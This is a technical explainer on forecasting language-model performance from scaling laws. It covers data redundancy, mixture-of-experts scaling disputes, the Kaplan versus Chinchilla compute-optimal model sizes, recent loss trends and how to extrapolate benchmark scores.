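Separating D from T could also help with forecasts like the earlier one for MaMMUT, which assumed fresh image-text pairs and overshot.

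### Redundant data and very long training

New text can also add little if it resembles text the model has already seen. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, using more than 400 language models with 20 million to seven billion parameters. They grouped similar documents into clusters and calculated the data's density, which rises with near-repetition. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, had a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowered it to 0.56, and selecting documents for variety lowered it to 0.47. For models with 100 million and 800 million parameters, gains slowed more on the denser data.

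Chen and colleagues also found that gains slow when a model trains on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size. To describe this, they multiplied the size and data terms by factors that depend on r, the number of training tokens per parameter:

L = 1.372 + 61.9 · R_N/N^0.272 + 455.3 · R_D/D^0.289

R_N = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−0.00114·r))

R_D = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−0.0081·r))

Both factors start at 1.5 and rise towards 2. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, r is 500 and the formula gives a loss of 2.78. If the factors stayed at their values for 20 tokens per parameter, the loss would be 2.56.

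For models with fewer than a billion parameters, Chen and colleagues fitted the curves to the first quarter of training and predicted the rest. For larger models, they also included the runs of all the smaller models in the fit. The table shows the average prediction errors.

| Training tokens | Ordinary formula | With the added factors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.76% | 0.89% |
| 30 billion | 1.15% | 0.25% |
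| 500 billion | 2.45% | 0.16% |

The ordinary formula tended to predict too low a loss, and its error grew with training length. The added factors did not improve the predictions at five billion tokens but removed most of the error at 500 billion.

This is good evidence that very long training bends the curve, but the formula doesn't capture redundancy. Its factors depend only on tokens per parameter, so it gives the same loss for the Pile before and after deduplication. The theory of redundancy is also weak, because it models the information gained from n samples of dense data as proportional to n^(−α). Taken literally, this means performance falls as data are added.

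The existing formula from Hoffmann and colleagues can explain one of the study's motivating examples. Chen and colleagues find it surprising that Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters outperforms the newer LLaMA 3 with eight billion, despite the newer model's better data and training. LLaMA 2 trained on two trillion tokens and LLaMA 3 on 15 trillion, so the two runs used similar amounts of compute. The formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the larger model, 1.92 against 1.95, because the smaller one is limited by its size.

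One precaution is to give every pilot the same number of tokens per parameter as the planned model, so that the factors R_N and R_D stay constant and can't bend the trend.

### A predicted limit for mixture-of-experts models

The best-documented dispute over a bend of this kind concerns mixture-of-experts models. A standard, or dense, transformer uses all of every layer to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, with sets of several versions called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few experts in a set. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the number used on any one token, called the active parameters, so the computation per token stays about the same.

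Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, asked how much experts help as models grow. They trained 168 models at six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters. Some were dense, and the others had between two and 512 experts and used one of three routing methods. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size.

Their first formula was a straight line in both log model size and log expert count. With N for active parameters and K for the number of experts, it is

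log L = a · log N + b · log K + d

Under this law, ten times as many experts would cut the loss by the same percentage at every model size. For S-BASE, the routing method that scaled best, the slopes fitted to the measurements instead imply a cut of 7.7% at 15 million parameters and 4.3% at 1.3 billion. The law's loss predictions were sometimes off by more than 0.2, and they overestimated performance most when both the model and the number of experts were large.

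Clark and colleagues therefore added an interaction term:

log L = a · log N + b · log K + c · log N · log K + d

The slope against log K is now b + c · log N, so it can change with model size. For S-BASE, held-out error in log loss fell from 0.0080 to 0.0060. Fitting a separate line at each model size gave 0.0046, which is about the best that any joint formula of this kind could do. The fitted c was positive for all three routing methods, so the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow.

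Extending that decline gives a model size at which experts stop helping. After adjusting further for very small and very large numbers of experts, Clark and colleagues estimate this size at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two methods. The S-BASE estimate is about 700 times the size of the largest model in their fit.

These cut-offs are sensitive to the details of the fit. A straight line through the S-BASE slopes at the smallest and largest sizes reaches zero at about 260 billion parameters instead of 937 billion. For the method that learned its routing by reinforcement learning, Clark and colleagues calculated that a change of only 0.01 in b would move the cut-off from 85 billion to nine billion. They also used that method to train one model with seven billion active parameters and 64 experts, and it still outperformed its dense counterpart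 by a wide margin.

The fitted decline could appear even if experts never became less useful. Clark and colleagues estimated that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts performs like a dense model with 370 million. Suppose experts always have the same effect as quadrupling the model's size. For models trained on 130 billion tokens, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues then gives a 16% cut in loss at 15 million parameters and a 5% cut at 1.3 billion. A straight line through those two results, with model size on a logarithmic axis, reaches zero at about 11 billion parameters. But under this assumption experts help at every size, and they would still cut the loss by 0.6% at a trillion parameters.

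The percentage shrinks because experts reduce only the size term in this example, while the floor and the data term make up more of the loss as models grow. The formula that Clark and colleagues fitted has neither a floor nor a data term, so its interaction term absorbs their effects. A positive c is therefore weak evidence for a size at which experts stop helping, though the measured decline may also have other causes.

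Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers applied only to training on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cut-offs to rise with longer training. In a small check at 15 million parameters, using fixed rather than learned routing, training on four times as much text lowered the loss by 0.05 for a dense model and by 0.07 for one with 512 experts. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that the fixed token count might understate the benefit of experts.

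### More text and smaller experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* by varying the amount of training text. This is not the study of benchmark accuracy from the previous section. They ran more than 100 experiments on 16 to 130 billion tokens, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters. They also varied the size of the experts. At a granularity of G, each ordinary expert is split into G smaller ones and each token goes to G of these smaller experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same.

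Their formula adds granularity to the size term and keeps a separate data term. The lines below give the fitted versions for 64 ordinary-sized experts' worth of parameters and for dense models, with N counting all parameters:

Experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Krajewski and colleagues concluded that, with the best settings for each, mixture-of-experts models outperform dense ones at every compute budget, by a widening margin. They estimated that a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model at 10^20 operations, and more than 40 times as much beyond 10^25. They attributed the earlier cut-off to short training, because if models grow while the amount of training text stays fixed, both kinds become badly undertrained and the dense model eventually performs better.

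Their own constants don't produce that reversal. On 130 billion tokens with ordinary-sized experts, the formulas give the mixture-of-experts model a loss 0.34 nats lower than the dense model's at 100 million active parameters, 0.31 lower at one billion and 0.27 lower at one trillion. As a percentage of the dense model's loss, the advantage grows slightly, from 11% to 14%. The mixture-of-experts model has a smaller data term than the dense model for any run longer than about a thousand tokens, so on this fit the dense model never catches up and there is no cut-off, even without extra text.

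The larger savings are less certain. By the usual 6 × N × D estimate, the largest mixture-of-experts model trained on the most text would have used about 7 × 10^19 operations, so the forecast at 10^25 operations is more than 100,000 times beyond the data. The fitted floor is also very low, and a different floor would change the exponents and the forecast.

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) provides more direct evidence by varying training length for very small models. With 10 million active parameters, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense ones when trained on 200 million tokens but better when trained on 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, they did worse on 400 million tokens but better on 2 billion. The shorter runs used 20 tokens per active parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio for dense models, so a comparison at that ratio alone would have favoured dense models.

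Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted dense and mixture-of-experts models with a single formula, using more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters:

L = a · K^δ · N^(α + γ·ln K) + b · K^ω · D^(β + ζ·ln K) + c

Here c is the floor, N is again the number of active parameters, and K is the number of experts after an adjustment for extreme values. The first term alone is the law that Clark and colleagues fitted. The second lets the effect of more text depend on the number of experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues chose this form to allow for earlier observations that experts help less as models grow on a fixed amount of text, and more as the amount of text grows at a fixed model size. They didn't discover either pattern independently, but the combined formula fitted their runs well.

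In this law, the compute-optimal model with experts has fewer active parameters than the dense one and trains on more tokens. At 10^21 operations, the best dense model has 5.7 billion parameters and trains on 29 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 2.85 billion active parameters and trains on 58 billion tokens. Training both kinds on the same amount of text, as Clark and colleagues did, can therefore put the models with experts at a disadvantage. When each model uses its own best split of compute between parameters and tokens, the predicted saving from experts grows with the compute budget.

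Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, used more than 300 models to reach the same conclusion about growth. They measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to match the loss of a model with experts, and found that this ratio rose as a power law in compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, they predicted a ratio of more than seven at 10^22 for their preferred design. They then trained a model with experts, which had 17.5 billion parameters with 0.85 billion active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The model with experts finished with a slightly lower training loss and used less than a seventh of the compute.

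That test is the strongest evidence here, because it compares real models at roughly 17 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. But it measures the saving at only one scale, so it can't confirm that the saving keeps growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) distinguishes experts that change the constants in a scaling law from experts that change its exponents. A better constant can give the same proportional saving at every scale, but a saving that keeps growing as a power law requires a better exponent, which is much harder to measure.

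Tian and colleagues found that making experts smaller reduced loss up to a granularity of around 12, after which loss rose again. They contrast this with the steady gains found by Krajewski and colleagues, but the two studies define granularity differently. A granularity of 12 in the first study equals 24 in the second, where the main experiments stopped at 16. Krajewski and colleagues also saw performance decline at 64 in a small model. The results are therefore compatible, and a straight line fitted to the gains from 1 to 16 would overestimate the gains soon after 16.

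The 2025 joint law still shows the benefit shrinking at a fixed token count, but the cut-off doesn't appear in any of the later fits. Estimates of the saving range from about seven times at 10^22 operations to 20 times at 10^20, partly because the studies used different designs and training lengths.

### Varying what was held fixed

A forecaster who sees a bend can test for this cause by changing the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. In the opening example, the one-billion-parameter pilot has a loss of 2.58 on 20 billion tokens, and the formula gives 2.33 on 200 billion. That drop of 0.25 nats is more than ten times the usual variation between runs. If the size and data terms add, the apparent floor of 2.23 falls by the same amount, to 1.97, so that floor can't be the entropy of text.

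The forecaster can also repeat the pilots with less text instead of more. Using two billion tokens would take a tenth of the compute of the original runs. If limited data caused the bend, the one-billion-parameter model's loss would rise to 3.07, and the level at which larger models flatten out would rise from 2.23 to 2.71. If the bend reflected a true floor, that level would not change. The forecaster can then fit the effects of model size and amount of text together, using runs in which the two don't always increase in step.

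If more text barely helps, the forecaster has ruled out a shortage of text, but something else may still be limiting the larger models. Mixture-of-experts models have many settings to check. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that the effects of design choices, such as the number of active experts, often depend on each other and can reverse direction. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies keep the attention and dense layers fixed while they vary the experts. A bend in such a study may disappear once those layers change too.

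Some limits will also apply to the planned model, so the forecast should include the bends they cause. Memory is one example, because it has to hold all the experts even though each token uses only a few. Under the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best model for a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory has at least 32 experts for a training budget of 10^21 operations, 16 for 10^22 and eight for 10^23. For 10^24, the best model is dense, but with 640 gigabytes it still has 16 experts.

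The same applies to text. A developer with only 20 billion tokens to train a ten-billion-parameter model should expect a loss of 2.39 if the formula holds. A forecast of 2.13, based on smaller pilot models whose training text grew with their size, would be too low.

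## Forecasts of language-model loss and of the best model size

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to forecast the lowest loss the budget allows and the model size that reaches it. Either forecast can be wrong even when the other is right. The best-known scaling laws for language models, which OpenAI published in 2020, had problems in both forecasts, for different reasons.

### No sign of a bend in 2020

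Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three power laws, none with a floor:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L(N) describes models trained on ample text until they almost stop improving, and L(D) describes large models trained on limited text. L(C) describes runs that split a compute budget optimally between model size and amount of text. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

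The researchers saw no deviation from these lines at the upper end, over ranges of up to eight orders of magnitude. They knew the loss had to level off eventually, because the entropy of text is above zero. But their models showed no sign of approaching that minimum loss, so they could not estimate it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. This favoured training very large models and stopping early, when their loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

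Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of both model size and compute because the trends looked cleaner that way, a choice that later mattered a great deal.

### Two laws that cross

Kaplan and colleagues then showed that their laws contradict each other. If the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, the training text grows only as about C^0.27. The data law gives the lowest loss possible with that much text, and this minimum falls more slowly than the loss predicted by the compute law. Above some compute budget, the compute law therefore predicts a loss below the minimum.

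The table follows both laws, using the constants from the study's appendix.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the compute law | Training tokens | Lowest loss under the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 20 billion | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 69 billion | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 240 billion | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 830 billion | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the lines meet at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Elsewhere they assume a larger batch size (the amount of text processed between updates), which roughly doubles the tokens used. With the rounded constants for that case, the lines meet at about ten times as much compute, 100,000 petaflop/s-days, and a loss of 1.49 nats per token.

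They concluded that the laws must break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing might be the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of its entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a floor of 1.69, but the close match means little because the two studies used different text and tokens.

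The crossing seemed remote in 2020, many orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had trained Gopher with 5.76 × 10^23 operations, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days.

The contradiction depends on the advice about model size. If the training text instead grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended, the data law falls as C^(−0.0475), almost parallel to the compute law's C^(−0.050), and the lines don't cross at any realistic budget. The contradiction was therefore an early sign that the recommended models were too large for their training text, but not good evidence about where loss levels off.

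### A new exponent for the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. In one, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four lengths of training, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, varied model size within each one, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the size with the lowest loss.

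Their third method used the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With a budget of C = 6 × N × D, a larger model must train on less text. The loss is lowest where a small proportional increase in size gains exactly as much as the matching decrease in text costs:

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in 2020. For every thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model size grows about 4.9 times as much with an exponent of 0.73 as with 0.50. At 10^21 operations, the older recommended size was 4.68 billion parameters and the newer one was 2.86 billion. Extending both to Gopher's budget gives about 480 billion and 69 billion. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the second method on web text and computer code, they got 0.50 and 0.53, so the lower exponent wasn't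 peculiar to one data set.

But even a small disagreement between exponents grows with extrapolation distance. The table shows how many training tokens each method recommends.

| Parameters | Lowest loss across runs | Fixed budgets | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |
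| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

The new study also changed the forecast of loss. If a developer increases compute a thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^24 operations, the 2020 law predicts that loss will fall by 29%, whatever its starting value. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a fall of 18%, from 2.33 to 1.91. A 29% drop from 2.33 would bring the loss to 1.65, below that formula's fitted floor.

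### Curvature that the projections left out

Hoffmann and colleagues found that their frontier of loss against compute was slightly curved. They fitted separate straight lines to its lower, middle and upper thirds, and these lines diverged when extended, so projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones.

The best model size also followed a curve, growing more slowly than a power law at high compute. This implied that the recommended models might still be too large. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the curvature but left it out of their projections.

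Loss can bend on log-log axes even when the best model size follows a straight line. The fitted formula has a floor, so its loss flattens (see "How a floor on the loss bends the line"). But the floor is a constant and drops out of the calculation of the best size, which follows an exact power law. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the curvature in best size that the runs showed. Because the fitting method gave more weight to the larger runs, that curvature could only lower the fitted exponent.

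### Testing the smaller size

To compare the old and new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 operations each, one with 2.80 billion parameters and one with 4.74 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. But their formula implies a gap of only about 0.02 nats, no more than the usual variation between repeated runs, so a single pair of runs at this scale is weak evidence.

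The larger test was more convincing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better on all 19 parts of the Pile on which they compared the models. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75, so its loss was about 0.08 nats per word lower.

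The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. It trained on four times as much text, so it may have seen more of the test material. But it also did better on most question-answering benchmarks, where Hoffmann and colleagues were less concerned about such leakage.

Choosing the wrong model size raises loss surprisingly little but wastes a great deal of compute. The table applies the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to Gopher's training compute budget. The last column gives the compute that a model of the best size would need to reach the same loss.

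| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Compute needed at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.93 | 100% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 83% |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.98 | 27% |
| 480 billion | 200 billion | 2.01 | 14% |

A developer who followed the 2020 advice and built a 480-billion-parameter model would end up only 0.08 nats above the best possible loss, but would waste about six-sevenths of the compute. Near the optimum, the curve is so flat that doubling the model's size hardly matters. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same flatness. In their fit, models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute.

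This flatness makes the best size hard to measure, because models of very different sizes have almost the same loss. It also means that a forecast of loss can be accurate even if the recommended size is wrong by a factor of two.

### Why the exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 result mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and much of the improvement comes near the end, when the rate is low. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their models the same schedule and used losses measured partway through. The loss 20 billion tokens into a run planned for 130 billion is higher than the final loss of a run planned for 20 billion. Using mid-run losses therefore makes short training look worse than it is, which distorts the comparison between enlarging the model and adding training text. In the Chinchilla experiments,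 schedules more than 25% longer than the training run noticeably raised the final loss.

The second explanation was curvature. Most models in the 2022 study had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that the way of counting parameters could account for most of the gap. As a transformer grows, its embedding parameters increase roughly in proportion to its width, while the rest increase with the cube of the width. They therefore wrote the total as

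N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. In smaller models, embeddings are the larger part.

They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was exactly right and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion without embeddings, about the range of the 2020 study. When they fitted the best model size to these curves without counting embeddings, the exponent was close to 0.73. The simulation had no noise and no badly chosen learning rates.

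The counting method creates a bend that causes the effect. The next table gives the local exponent for the best model size, calculated from the same relation and the constants in the Chinchilla formula. This calculation also leaves embeddings out of compute.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as share of total | Local exponent for the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
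| 10 million | 51% | 0.83 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.56 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.47 |

A straight line through this whole range has a slope far above 0.47, and extending it to 100 billion parameters gives recommended model sizes that are much too large. Leaving out the embeddings made the loss trend look straighter but caused the trend in the best model size to curve.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained new models instead of simulating them. They reproduced the high exponent, then removed the gap by counting the compute used by the last layer, shortening the warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises), and tuning the optimizer separately for different model sizes. Contrary to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, they found that matching the learning-rate decay to the length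 of the run was not essential.

The causes of the gap overlap, so these results don show how much each one contributed. The counting method matters only because the 2020 models were small, so "counting" and "curvature" are largely the same problem. Counting has the best support, from both a simulation and real training runs. Warm-up length and optimizer settings also contributed in the real runs. Learning-rate decay, the first explanation proposed, has the weakest support. None of these causes explains the milder curvature at high compute in the 2022 study, which counted all parameters.

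The 2022 estimates also needed correction. The bootstrap range for the third method's exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data points from a figure in the original study and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the recovered data poorly. The new constants gave an exponent of about 0.51 and a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The best sizes in the two tables based on the original fit are therefore probably too small, and the recommended amounts of text too large.

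The loss floor has remained less certain than the ratio. The earlier values were 1.69 and 1.82, and a fit to the recovered data that held out the largest models and longest runs for testing gave 1.91.

### When size and text interact

That last estimate comes from *Skaling* (2026), by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta. They questioned the Chinchilla formula's assumption that the effects of model size and text are additive, so that a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it trains on. They estimated the slopes of the loss directly from neighbouring runs and found that increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate reductions.

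Their formula adds one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, it is the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to Farseer, a published collection of 404 runs, and to 134 runs of their own. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. They used the fits to predict the loss of runs with larger models and more text than any run in the fit. The table gives the average errors. It also covers fits to only the runs that used the least compute, which were those of small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly.

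| Runs used in the fit | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, all sizes and lengths | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Farseer, cheapest runs only | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Meta's runs, all sizes and lengths | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Meta's runs, cheapest runs only | 14.6% | 1.2% |

The first row shows almost no benefit, and the test sets were small, with seven runs for Farseer and three for Meta. The new formula's advantage is clearest when the forecaster can run only pilots that use little compute.

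In the third row, the Chinchilla formula was too pessimistic. For a model with eight billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, about the size of the runs Meta held out, the published constants give a loss of 2.19 under the Chinchilla formula and 2.09 under the Skaling formula. The Skaling forecasts were within 1% on average, so the real models evidently did better than the Chinchilla formula predicted. Extending a line with no floor too far causes the opposite error, a predicted loss that is too low.

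The two formulas differ much more at larger scales. For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, they predict losses of about 1.85 and 1.5. The gap comes mostly from the floor, which is 1.75 in one fit and 1.14 in the other. On the Farseer runs, the Skaling floor is almost zero, at 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean that text has no entropy. A low k makes the excess loss shrink more slowly, which can look like a high floor, and none of their runs was large enough to distinguish the two effects. Forecasts at that scale depend mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

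The interaction affects the best model size only indirectly. Raising the bracket to the power k changes every loss but not the order of the losses, so for given values of A, B, α and β the best size stays the same. But adding k to the fit changes the values of the other constants, and with them the recommended size. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then grows as

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

On the Farseer runs, β is larger than α, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. Two estimates that assumed no formula also showed a fall, with exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, close to the −0.11 from the Skaling formula. The Chinchilla formula gave +0.03, a slight rise. At 2 × 10^25 operations, it gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the other estimates give 20 to 40.

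On Meta's own runs, by contrast, α is 0.73 and β is 0.63, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, with an exponent of about 0.07. Videau and colleagues say that the direction depends on the data set. Their work therefore casts doubt on any fixed ratio as a universal rule, but it doesn't establish that larger models should train on fewer tokens per parameter.

The interaction also varies. In fits to computer code and to the recovered Chinchilla data, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula was only about as accurate as the old one. Training settings may partly explain the difference. Videau and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each run, and warn that poor tuning could hide an interaction or shift the best ratio.

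### Loss forecasts that held

Some loss forecasts have been accurate for models trained with far more compute than those used to make the forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run.

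OpenAI made this forecast by fitting a power law with a floor, which isn't straight on logarithmic axes, although the forecast's success is sometimes cited as proof that scaling follows a straight line. The result shows that the loss above the floor kept shrinking at a steady rate over four orders of magnitude of compute. It covers only one model from one company, with a consistent training recipe, and outsiders can't tell how many similar forecasts failed.

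Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) published more of their working in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They predicted the loss of two models from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, which is 20 per parameter. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. Their formula also had a floor and allowed the ratio of tokens to parameters to vary.

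A forecaster who keeps that ratio fixed can use an even simpler curve. Videau and colleagues divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with its own ratio, and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. They fitted a separate power law with a floor to the remaining runs in each group, and these curves predicted the 112 held-out losses with an average error of 1.0%. The Skaling formula, fitted once to all the remaining runs, had an average error of 0.6%, and the Chinchilla formula had one of 2.3%. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, where most developers would want to train, the separate curves did best, at 0.8%, and the Chinchilla formula did worst, at 3.5%.

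If every pilot uses the same ratio of text to model size, the two always increase together, and the forecaster can't tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs of this kind and tested them at other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used to combine size and text. Pilots at one ratio can therefore support a good forecast of loss for a larger model at that ratio, but they provide little evidence about whether the ratio is the best one.

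The successful forecasters all kept the training recipe and data consistent, used a curve with a floor, and predicted loss rather than the best model size. Their errors of around 1% are small next to the 29% drop in loss that the 2020 law predicted for a thousandfold increase in compute. But a 1% error can still represent a lot of compute. At a loss of 1.93, the Chinchilla formula implies that lowering the loss by 1% would take about 70% more compute.

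### Pretraining loss in 2026

Loss is still falling in the newest public figures, but they aren't enough to tell whether it follows the trend predicted from smaller models. In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in these figures, from a fall of about 0.022 a year before February 2026 to about 0.156 a year since. At those rates, the loss fell by roughly 0.07 in about the first three years and by 0.12 in the next nine months.

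Raschka took the data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau, and that conclusion is right. The slow decline in loss up to 2025 was not the approach to a floor, since any floor for this text must lie below the losses OpenAI has reached since.

In December, Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. The decline is less likely to be peculiar to one company because it appears at two with separate models and data.

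But both curves have time on the horizontal axis, so they can't be used to test the trend against compute. A forecaster would need to know the compute behind each model, and would also need pilots trained with the same recipe to predict a model's loss.

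## Benchmark scores and reinforcement-learning gains

A developer who has correctly forecast a model's loss still doesn't know how many exam questions or programming tasks the model will get right. Scores on such benchmarks are harder to extrapolate than loss, partly because they can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so a rising score must eventually level off.

### A line that leaves the scale

Suppose a reference model scores 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points. On a semi-log plot, this trend is a straight line and reaches 100% after five tenfold increases.

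A logistic curve can have the same slope in the middle and still respect both limits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4·x))

Here p is the score as a fraction, and x is the number of tenfold increases in compute over the reference model (negative for smaller models).

| Compute relative to the reference | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | −10% | 8% |
| 10^−4 | 10% | 17% |
| 10^−2 | 30% | 31% |
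| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^2 | 70% | 69% |
| 10^4 | 90% | 83% |
| 10^6 | 110% | 92% |

Over the 10,000-fold range in the middle, the curve and the line never differ by more than one point. A score near 50% on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of 1.6 points from chance alone, so a forecaster whose pilot runs fall in that range could easily mistake the curve for a line.

The curve's local slope is 0.4 · p · (1 − p) for each tenfold increase, which is 10 points when the score is 50% but only 3.6 points when it is 10% or 90%. A straight line through pilots on this curve can therefore predict too low or too high, depending on where the pilots are. A line through the scores at 10^−6 and 10^−5 rises by 3.6 points per tenfold increase and predicts 30% for the reference model, which scores 50%. A line through the scores at 10^−1 and 1 rises by almost 10 points per tenfold increase and predicts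 89% at 10^4, where the curve gives 83%.

Plotting the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns the logistic curve into a straight line. Like subtracting the floor from a loss, this works only if the assumed limits are correct. The log-odds plot bends if the true ceiling is 90% because some answer keys are wrong, or if guessing alone earns 25%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note that earlier studies by Finnveden and by Owen tried linear and sigmoidal (S-shaped) curves for extrapolating benchmark scores from compute or pretraining loss. Ruan and colleagues extended the sigmoid to many model families at once. They took the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and found that a single combined measure of ability explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family,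 this measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the measure for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT, so a line from one family is a poor guide to another. R² was above 0.9 in each family they plotted, but this is less impressive for the families that contain only three to five models.

### When every pilot scores close to zero

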